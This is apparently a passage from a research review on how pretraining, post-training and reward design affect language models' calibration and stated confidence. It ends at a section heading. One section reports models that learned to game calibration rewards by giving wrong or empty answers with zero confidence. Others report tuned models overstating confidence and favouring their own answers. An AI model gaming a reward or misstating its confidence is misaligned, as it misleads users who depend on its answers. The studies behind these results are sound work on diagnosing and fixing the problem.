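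In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wagner and Abend distinguish estimating a distribution from predicting a response. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates faithful reports of tosses should write "heads" 60% of the time. A model guessing the result of an unseen toss should always write "heads", because that guess is right most often. If a user asks for the chance of heads, the model should write "60%". All three replies are consistent with the same knowledge of the coin, but the model's probability of writing "heads" matches the coin's probability only when it imitates the reports.

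Training text contains guesses as well as reports. If every writer who guesses the toss makes the sensible guess, "heads", a perfect model of that text also writes "heads". The model then learns to make point predictions under the log loss, because the text consists of them.

The same thing could happen with the silver deficit from the first section. Suppose analysts publish best estimates between 115 and 120 million ounces, but each would privately admit that theirs could be off by 20 million. A model that perfectly reproduces their articles gives almost all its probability to numbers between 115 and 120. That range reflects how much the published estimates differ, which is much less than the analysts' uncertainty about the deficit. Training with a proper scoring rule doesn't correct this, because the analysts left that uncertainty out of their articles.

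Wagner and Abend conclude that developers shouldn't treat token probabilities as probabilities of events, and that models should instead state the probabilities of events in their answers. They don't consider a loss of sample spread after post-training a defect in itself, because a model trying to be accurate should always give its best answer. That seems right for a model whose job is to answer questions, but it makes accurate stated probabilities more important. Log loss on ordinary text doesn't ensure that a model's statements about its confidence are accurate. Wagner and Abend also acknowledge that words are a limited way to express complicated distributions.

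Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, accepts that the probability of a phrase differs from the probability of an event, but still finds token probabilities useful. In one example, a medical model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After the prompt is reworded, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40, but the phrases mean the same thing and their combined probability is still 0.60. Dixon then uses separate data to convert the grouped probabilities into probabilities of the patient's condition, which might turn 0.60 into 0.51. In his experiments with two models, these converted probabilities did better than the numbers the models printed. This weakens the case for relying only on stated confidence, although the method needs reference probabilities to calibrate against.

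### Why a calibrated text model makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala show that matching the training text can even conflict with telling the truth. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Many such facts appear only once in the training text, and new text will contain others that never appeared there.

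The share of future facts that are absent from the training data will be roughly the share of training facts that appeared exactly once, according to a standard statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate. A calibrated model has to give about the same total probability to statements absent from its training data. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all the new statements it produces are false.

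Under simplifying assumptions, including error-free training text with at most one fact per document, Kalai and Vempala prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{false statements} \ge \text{facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and the first three quantities are shares between 0 and 1. Suppose half the facts in a million documents appear only once, and each true fact has a million false alternatives. A perfectly calibrated model would then make false statements at a rate of at least 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%. A model that only repeated facts in its training text would make no false statements, but its miscalibration would have to be at least 0.49.

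Kalai and Vempala construct an artificial model that is nearly calibrated and makes false statements at a rate no higher than the share of facts seen once, so the bound can't be much better in general. But they find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, or on facts that follow from rules, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

Kalai and Vempala say that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. It applies to a model that generates text without a prompt, in the proportions of ordinary writing, where people rarely stop to admit ignorance. Post-training can reduce false statements by moving the model away from those proportions. Wagner and Abend object to the assumption that a model's generated text should be calibrated. The theorem holds even if they are right, because it only describes what follows if the text is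 calibrated. Some loss of this kind of calibration is an improvement for a user who wants true answers.

### Which stages the claim can cover

The claim that accuracy training can't teach a model how widely to spread its probability is therefore wrong about pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same score, so any narrowing at that stage has to come from the responses chosen for training.

The claim can apply to reinforcement learning with pointwise rewards, and to decisions based on accuracy alone, such as when to stop training. The log-loss theory does not guarantee calibration in these cases, but a model could still be calibrated. In practice, training may stop well before the model reaches the narrow distribution that maximises the reward.

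## Models compared before and after post-training

If the arguments so far are right, a model should be fairly well calibrated after pretraining and too confident after training that rewards single answers. Researchers can check this by comparing the pretrained and post-trained versions of the same model. Developers usually call the post-trained version "instruction-tuned", because it has learned to follow instructions.

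### The first comparisons

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested pretrained models at the AI company Anthropic, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. They showed each model a question with lettered options and measured the probability it gave each letter, so different phrasings of an answer couldn't split its probability. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, even on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included a few example questions with answers.

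Accuracy and calibration both depended heavily on the question format. Both got worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing four concrete answers is apparently easier for a model than judging whether any of them is true.

The researchers also had the models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true, called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but adding examples improved its calibration. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model was well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

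Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick test on a model that had been through RLHF, and its calibration looked very poor. They then raised its temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one. They used a temperature of 2.5, which would change probabilities of 97% for one option and 1% for each of three others to about 68% and 11%. This single adjustment largely repaired calibration on three tests.

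Changing the temperature never alters which option a model rates most probable. That this change repaired calibration suggests that RLHF had made the model's probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them, which counts against the strongest version of the claim. But Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot fix.

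OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew much wider attention to the problem. OpenAI plotted GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy before and after post-training, again using the probabilities of the answer letters. The pretrained model was well calibrated and the post-trained one was significantly worse, as Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) recount in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*. OpenAI also reported that post-training improved the model's factuality. The plots cover only one model and one way of measuring confidence, though people have cited them ever since as evidence that post-training ruins calibration.

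### Outcomes that the inputs don't settle

Most benchmark questions have one right answer, so a model that becomes more confident after tuning may just have become better at answering. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, avoided this ambiguity by asking about outcomes that the inputs don't determine. They gave models ten facts about a person in a US census survey, such as age and sex, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten facts earn different amounts, so even an ideal forecaster would often be far from certain.

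The test covered 160,000 people and eight models, each in a pretrained and a tuned version. Cruz and colleagues asked each model for a lettered answer and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. Separately, they asked it to write a probability as a number. They also calculated the AUROC, which here measures how well the scores separate people above the income line from people below it. Each cell in the table gives the pretrained model's result, then the tuned model's.

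| Model | ECE, lettered answer | AUROC, lettered answer | ECE, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.27 → 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.13 → 0.11 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.07 → 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.15 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.36 → 0.16 |
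| Gemma 7B | 0.24 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.15 → 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.37 → 0.28 |

With lettered answers, calibration got worse after tuning in six of the eight pairs. The AUROC, which here measures how well a model ranks people by income, rose in six pairs and fell in none. In the clearest case, Llama 3 70B, the AUROC didn't change, but average confidence went from 7 percentage points below accuracy to 22 points above. The models' scores bunched around 50% before tuning and were often close to 0 or 100% afterward.

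Cruz and colleagues then varied how many facts they gave Mixtral 8x7B about each person, starting with only place of birth and race and adding two facts at a time. Both the pretrained and tuned versions gave less confident scores when they had fewer facts, as they should. But the tuned model's scores were much more spread out at every stage, with a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the pretrained model. Tuning pushed the scores towards the extremes even when the facts provided little information about income.

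These results support the claim that post-training narrows a model's uncertainty, but they don't show that it makes good calibration worse. The pretrained models were already badly calibrated because they were underconfident. A simple logistic regression trained on 1.5 million people had an ECE of 0.03, far better than any of them.

Seven of the eight tuned models were better calibrated when they wrote a probability than when they chose a letter. So was GPT-4o mini, which has no public pretrained version. Its calibration error was 0.24 when it chose a letter and 0.05 when it wrote a probability. Cruz and colleagues conclude that tuning generally improves written probabilities, but on the income question it improved them in only four of the eight pairs.

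### More models and more measures

Later studies found the same pattern in newer models, with exceptions. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared 15 pairs of open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They calculated many measures of uncertainty from token probabilities, such as the probability of the most likely token and the entropy of the top few. Tuning significantly worsened calibration on many of these measures across 421 four-option general-knowledge questions. The probability of the chosen letter was well calibrated for most models but badly misleading for the tuned versions of every Llama 2 and Mistral model.

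When Moore and colleagues asked those general-knowledge questions without showing the options, some measures became better calibrated after tuning, even though the tuned models gave significantly fewer right answers. The effect of tuning therefore depends on how the question is asked as well as on the model. The calibration errors are hard to interpret because most of the measures are entropies, which aren't estimates of the chance of being right.

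Müller and colleagues closely followed the GPT-4 comparison but extended it to as many as 20 open models from five developers, with questions ranging from grade-school arithmetic to graduate-level science. Most tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single letter, though some Mistral models did not. Calibration usually got worse too, by widely varying amounts. They caution that ECE alone can miss the problem, as it did for the invented model in the first section that was 60% confident in every answer.

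Müller and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put almost all their probability on one answer letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were less extreme and better calibrated. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weigh several options before settling on one. The differences vary more by developer than by model size or design, so the researchers suspect that they come from details of training that the developers haven't disclosed.

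In a separate experiment with 685,000 long answers, Müller and colleagues compared four ways of measuring confidence in tuned and reasoning models. Stated percentages clustered on a few high values and mostly had little to do with whether the answer was right. P(True) was often close to 100%, perhaps because the model was already committed to one line of reasoning. Sample spread, based on ten samples per question, was the best-calibrated measure, and the samples disagreed more on harder questions.

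This result is surprising if pointwise rewards eliminate the spread between samples. These models had clearly kept enough spread to be informative, so post-training had stopped well short of the extreme that maximises such a reward. When a model reasons before answering, much of its uncertainty may lie in which line of reasoning it follows, which the probability of the final letter can't show. Müller and colleagues left pretrained models out of this experiment because those models handled the task poorly, so the experiment can't show whether post-training had reduced the spread, only that some useful spread remained.

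### Whether longer reasoning makes models overconfident

If reasoning can hide uncertainty, more reasoning might make calibration worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four early reasoning models, released between December 2024 and February 2025, by asking for an answer and a percentage confidence. The models were usually overconfident and often claimed more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They did worst on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for GPT-4, where every model got less than 40% right.

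Two of the models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, let users control how long the model reasons. Mei and colleagues ran both at low, medium and high settings. Averaged over all the questions, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although they concluded that it makes models more overconfident. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced the ECE by 5.5%.

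The evidence for growing overconfidence comes from the questions where extra reasoning didn't help much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose much more. On questions that a model got wrong at every setting, Mei and colleagues found that the ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The always-wrong questions are weaker evidence than they look because accuracy on them is zero by definition. The ECE therefore equals the average confidence, so it goes up whenever confidence does. A model that became more confident because it got more questions right overall could easily have a higher ECE on the ones it still got wrong. The SimpleQA result doesn't have this problem, and it supports the narrower conclusion that longer reasoning can raise confidence without a matching gain in accuracy when the model lacks the facts.

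Mei and colleagues also gave models their earlier reasoning in a new session and asked them to find flaws in it. One model had dated a commission from the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, when the right answer was 1969. After reviewing its reasoning, it lowered its confidence to 20%. This review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on the hardest questions but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

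Comparing the low and high settings doesn't test a training objective, because both use the same trained model. Any difference between them comes from how people use the model after training.

### Whether the chat format is to blame

The input format, rather than the training, could explain the gap between pretrained and tuned models. A tuned model normally receives text in a chat template, which marks some passages as the user's and others as the assistant's, while a pretrained model receives plain text. If researchers test each version in its usual format, they can't tell whether the training or the template caused the overconfidence.

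*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of tuning from that of the template by also testing tuned models without the template. The study tested six models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) from the probabilities of all four answer letters.

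| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Tuning raised the average ECE by 0.13 and the template added about 0.03, so the template accounts for roughly a sixth of the increase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models for their confidence directly, using P(True), a percentage and a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high". For every model and method, the pretrained version was better calibrated than the tuned one, with or without the template. The template had mixed effects with these methods, and it improved P(True) in three of the six models.

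Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues next tested whether models are biased towards their own answers. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had just given it, or in the user's message. The models' average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as their own, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. The researchers call this "ownership bias". They would expect the opposite from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users.

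The effect also appeared on maths problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kadavath and colleagues reported something similar in 2022: models tended to rate their own samples as more plausible. Nothing explicitly marked which text those pretrained models had written, whereas a chat template labels the model's own text.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence, which requires no retraining. They say this can restore calibration to about the level of the pretrained model, but their P(True) results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model. The change reduces the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.11 to about 0.02, slightly better than its pretrained version. It reduces the ECE of Gemma 3 4B from 0.65 to about 0.40, which is still far above the pretrained version's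 0.02.

The change might also help simply by lowering the model's confidence in everything. The main test asked about all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and an overconfident model would improve its ECE this way. Consistent with this explanation, average confidence fell by about as much as the ECE did, by 0.27 and 0.26 for phrases and by 0.18 each for percentages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found no clear difference in how confidence behaved for right and wrong answers. So the test shows that a small change in format can make a tuned model less confident, but not that the model can identify which answers deserve less confidence.

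### What else post-training changes

The chat-template experiment removes one difference between the two versions of a model. But developers also train the tuned version on new text and with new rewards, and either could reduce its uncertainty.

The training text can do this without any pointwise reward if every example response gives one firm answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that identified instruction tuning and the use of synthetic text as main causes of miscalibration.

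They also cite work finding that the reward model in RLHF often prefers confident responses whether or not they are correct, which would teach overconfidence directly. The effect of pointwise rewards, by contrast, doesn't depend on a biased grader. Mei and colleagues explain the GPT-4 result by pointing out that reinforcement learning objectives aren't proper scoring rules. That explanation is consistent with the mathematics, but the GPT-4 plots would look much the same if biased raters or one-sided examples had caused the change.

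The type of objective alone can't explain why the size of the effect varies so much. In plain text, tuning raised the ECE by 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B. Training strength, the choice of examples and model size could all contribute, and comparing two released versions can't separate them. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to train copies of the same model on the same questions and change only how they score the answers.

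## Experiments that add a reward for honest confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model on the same questions with different rewards. One copy earned points only for right answers. The other also stated its confidence and lost points when that confidence was inaccurate. They call the second method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

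### How the added term works

Under RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $q$ and that outcome. A right answer at 80% confidence therefore earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while a wrong one at the same confidence loses 0.64. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

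$$p\,\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero when the stated confidence $q$ equals the real chance $p$ of being right, so stating confidence honestly maximizes the expected reward. That reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right.

In the earlier two-answer example, A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Answering A with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, answering B with 40% confidence earns 0.16, and answering A with 100% confidence earns 0.20. Under a correctness-only reward, answering A earns 0.60 on average, regardless of the stated confidence.

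The added term doesn't restore the variety of answers across samples. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, with honest confidence in each, gets an average reward of only 0.28. RLCR therefore still pushes the model towards giving one answer every time, but it teaches the model to attach an honest probability to that answer. RLCR also scores only one confidence number for one answer, so it can't teach a model how wide to make an interval around a quantity.

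The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails when added to the correctness reward. A model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right then has an expected reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. An answer with an even chance of being right gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, gets 0. The wrong answer therefore has a higher expected reward than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

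The table shows the expected reward of an honest model under four rewards. Where the number is negative, the model would get more reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness plus log score | Squared-error penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
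| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this problem. At any confidence level, the confidence penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the points for being right. With squared error, that excess is never more than 1. With the log score, it grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

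### One model, two rewards

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. Its questions came from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from two paragraphs and ignore irrelevant ones. Damani and colleagues altered the training set so that a third of the questions had both necessary paragraphs, a third had one and a third had neither. They trained on 20,000 of these questions without a KL penalty, which would have kept the model closer to its starting probabilities.

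The RLCR copy reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong and then stated its confidence. The correctness-only copy just reasoned and answered, so at test time the researchers added an unfinished sentence about its confidence to its output and let it fill in the number.

They tested both copies on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with the two paragraphs needed to answer it, and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

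| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| **Six other datasets** | | | | |
| Starting model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the extra term lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, within the margin of error of about 3 points, and almost eliminated the calibration error.

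The paper's abstract says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 under the correctness-only reward. It fell because accuracy rose by 23 points, not because the model became more cautious in its confidence. The correctness-only model got 37% of the questions wrong, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model that reports 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy by its error rate, and each wrong answer adds 1 to the Brier total while each right answer adds nothing. Its AUROC would also be 0.50, as it was here. The error rate, ECE and Brier score also matched on the other datasets, at 0.46.

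The starting model was already very overconfident. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so the model's average confidence was at most about 93% on both HotpotQA and the other datasets. Correctness-only training raised it to nearly 100%. Accuracy on the other datasets barely changed, so the added confidence raised the ECE there from 0.40 to 0.46. The reward therefore made calibration somewhat worse, but the model's stated confidence had been almost useless before training. This doesn't conflict with the theory of next-token training, which covers the spread of a pretrained model's answers and not the confidence it states in words.

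Damani and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, ended with an ECE of 0.38 under the correctness-only reward and 0.09 under RLCR. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-8B (0.36 and 0.23), and correctness-only training had hardly changed that model's calibration. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths problems instead, the two rewards gave almost the same accuracy on maths (72.9% and 72.7%), but the ECE was 0.26 for correctness-only and 0.10 for RLCR.

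### Prompts, probes and classifiers

The two copies of the model received different instructions as well as different rewards, and the written analysis might have improved calibration by itself. To check, the researchers gave the correctness-only model the RLCR instructions, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

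Another option is to leave the correctness-only model alone and train something else to judge its answers. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier to predict from each question and solution whether the answer was right. On HotpotQA its ECE was 0.07 and its AUROC was 0.66, almost as good as RLCR, but this approach requires running two large models. A linear probe, which calculates a confidence from a weighted sum of the first model's internal activations, was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55.

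The correctness-only model's token probabilities were more informative than its stated confidence. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the tokens in its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence. These probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but still ranked the answers fairly well. For the model trained on maths, average token probability was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.52, while a classifier reached 0.78 on that model's solutions. In both cases, information about which answers were right remained after correctness-only training, even though the stated confidence didn't reflect it.

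One further run comes close to testing whether the damage can be undone. The researchers trained the finished correctness-only model again, using only the squared-error penalty. They applied this training to the analysis and the confidence but not to the reasoning or the answer, so the penalty did not push the model to change its answers. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08.

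However, the later training had mostly taught the model the right average confidence, without teaching it which answers deserved more. The AUROC was only 0.53, and the Brier score was 0.24, the same as if the model had given every answer a confidence of 62% (0.62 × 0.38 is about 0.24). Damani and colleagues suggest that correctness-only training may have left a poor starting point by reducing the variety in the model's outputs, and that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other. A single run can't distinguish these explanations. It gives the strongest version of the claim some support, though the classifier's results suggest that the model's solutions still contained usable signs of error.

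Rewarding "I don't know" was less effective. In another run, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.5. When the researchers then told the model not to abstain and measured its confidence, its ECE was 0.31. This reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half, the limitation of single confidence thresholds described earlier.

### When a wrong answer pays

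The theory predicts that a badly chosen reward will teach a model to give answers it expects to be wrong. Damani and colleagues tested this with a small guessing game in which a hidden process repeatedly picks one of five options with unequal probabilities. The model sees up to five picks before it predicts the next, and it can also reply with −1, which is never right. After training with the log score, the model replied −1 with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was 0.00. After training with squared error, it made real predictions, with 34% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

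The log-score reward didn't cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. But when the researchers removed the reward for correctness and applied the squared-error penalty to the whole response, accuracy fell to 0% there too. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its ECE was 0.00, a perfect calibration score.

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues compared many more rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, using three small models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the collapse can be partial, with a model giving up mainly on hard questions. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on questions from an altered version of HotpotQA similar to the one used for RLCR.

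| Reward during training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared-error penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the squared-error penalty makes a wrong answer with zero confidence earn more reward than the model's best guess whenever that guess has less than a one-half chance of being right. As expected, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence.

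The effect also depends on the questions. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, both the doubled penalty and the log score reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, an easier set, the doubled penalty did almost no harm. Tan and colleagues don't know exactly when accuracy collapses, but they prevented it with the log score by reducing the score's weight to about a fifth. Wrong answers then earn more reward only when the chance of being right is around 1% or less, and accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model.

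The same paper connects RLCR with the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for exams. An answer can be graded at every possible confidence threshold, with the model treated as abstaining wherever the threshold is above its stated confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that a weighted average of these grades rewards both honesty and accuracy. With a weight of $2(1-t)$ on threshold $t$, a right answer at confidence $q$ earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, which is the RLCR reward. A trainer can therefore get a full scale of confidence by combining grades that each show only whether the model would answer at one threshold.

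These guarantees apply to the policy that maximises the reward, and training may not reach that policy. With one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe, accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was still only 33%, compared with 53% for the correctness-only reward.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can estimate its chance of answering a question correctly before it starts reasoning, or judge its answer once it has one. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to do both in *CALIBER*. If a model gets a question right in six of ten attempts, its confidence before reasoning should be 0.6 every time, because nothing yet distinguishes the attempts that will succeed. Its confidence afterwards should be 1 for the six correct answers and 0 for the others, or as close as the model can get by examining its own work. CALIBER adds a squared-error penalty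 for each confidence estimate to the reward for correctness.

The study trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems. It is a fairer test of the correctness-only reward because every version started from a model that had already learned to include confidence numbers in its responses. The results below are for the confidence stated after reasoning, on maths problems not used in training.

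| | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.64 | 75.1% | 0.137 | 0.61 |
| Correctness-only | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.50 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.75 | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.81 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.81 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.80 |

After training with the correctness-only reward, the models' confidence again barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although these models had started out better at this than the earlier ones. The 30-billion-parameter model became 8 points more accurate, which should have reduced its calibration error if its confidence had stayed the same, but the error rose.

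The change was larger on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. After correctness-only training on maths, the bigger model's accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, while its average confidence rose from at most 79%, by the same calculation as before, to almost 100%. This is good evidence that training for right answers can make a model's stated confidence more extreme than its improvement justifies. The change was a side effect, because the reward never scored the stated confidence. Training might have encouraged more assertive reasoning, which then raised the confidence, but the study didn't test this.

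Adding a single squared-error term fixed most of the calibration problem on the trained task, as it had for Damani and colleagues. The extra confidence estimate before reasoning helped the smaller model considerably. For the larger model, the difference between an ECE of 0.029 and 0.022 is too small to mean much, especially since Finlay and colleagues used the same held-out problems to choose which stage of each training run to report.

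They also tested a version that stated its confidence only before reasoning. At the larger size its ECE was 0.023, almost as low as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.51. It had learned to state roughly its average accuracy every time, like the invented model in the first section that gave everything 60% confidence.

The researchers swapped the two targets to check whether each confidence needs its own. The swap made little difference to the smaller model on maths, but it raised the ECE of both models on each of three kinds of question outside the training data, in one case from 0.025 to 0.143. This suggests that the choice of target matters most on unfamiliar questions. CALIBER was harder to train, since the smaller model spent 400 of its 500 training steps learning only the confidence it gives before reasoning. Without this preparation, those estimates collapsed to a handful of values.

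### Separate targets for answers and confidence

Like reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation can raise accuracy without improving calibration. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy is given a question along with extra help, such as a worked solution, while the student copy is given only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

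Zhang, Peng and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) that this also trains the student to copy the teacher's confidence. The teacher can be nearly certain because it has seen the solution, but the student learns to sound equally certain without having seen it.

The experiments tested two distillation methods on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, using science questions and tasks that involve software tools. Average stated confidence rose in all eight combinations of method, model and task type, in one case to 99.6%. The paper reports that distillation made overconfidence worse, but in its results the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight, because accuracy rose more than confidence. The models were still badly overconfident. With one method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions rose from 31% to 49%, while its average confidence rose from 90%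 to 97%.

The proposed remedy changes only the confidence target. The student answers each question several times without help, and the trainer calculates the share of right answers. That share replaces the confidence stated in the training text, while the reasoning and answer stay the same. Eight attempts per question were enough. Compared with ordinary distillation, the new target improved calibration with little change in accuracy. For Qwen3-8B on the science questions, the ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.27, and accuracy went from 49.1% to 50.0%. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the ECE fell from 0.43 to 0.18, and accuracy went from 45.2% to 44.8%.

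Zhang and colleagues also report that RLCR reduces accuracy more than its inventors found. RLCR was less accurate in all four of their comparisons, by 4 to 9 points. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B reached 74.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 65.8% with RLCR. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to get the best out of RLCR. But Finlay and colleagues saw a bigger loss on GPQA after training on maths. Their larger model scored 59.9% with the correctness-only reward and 42.8% with RLCR. CALIBER scored 58.0% on the same test, so a loss that large is avoidable.

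### Weaker results on unfamiliar questions

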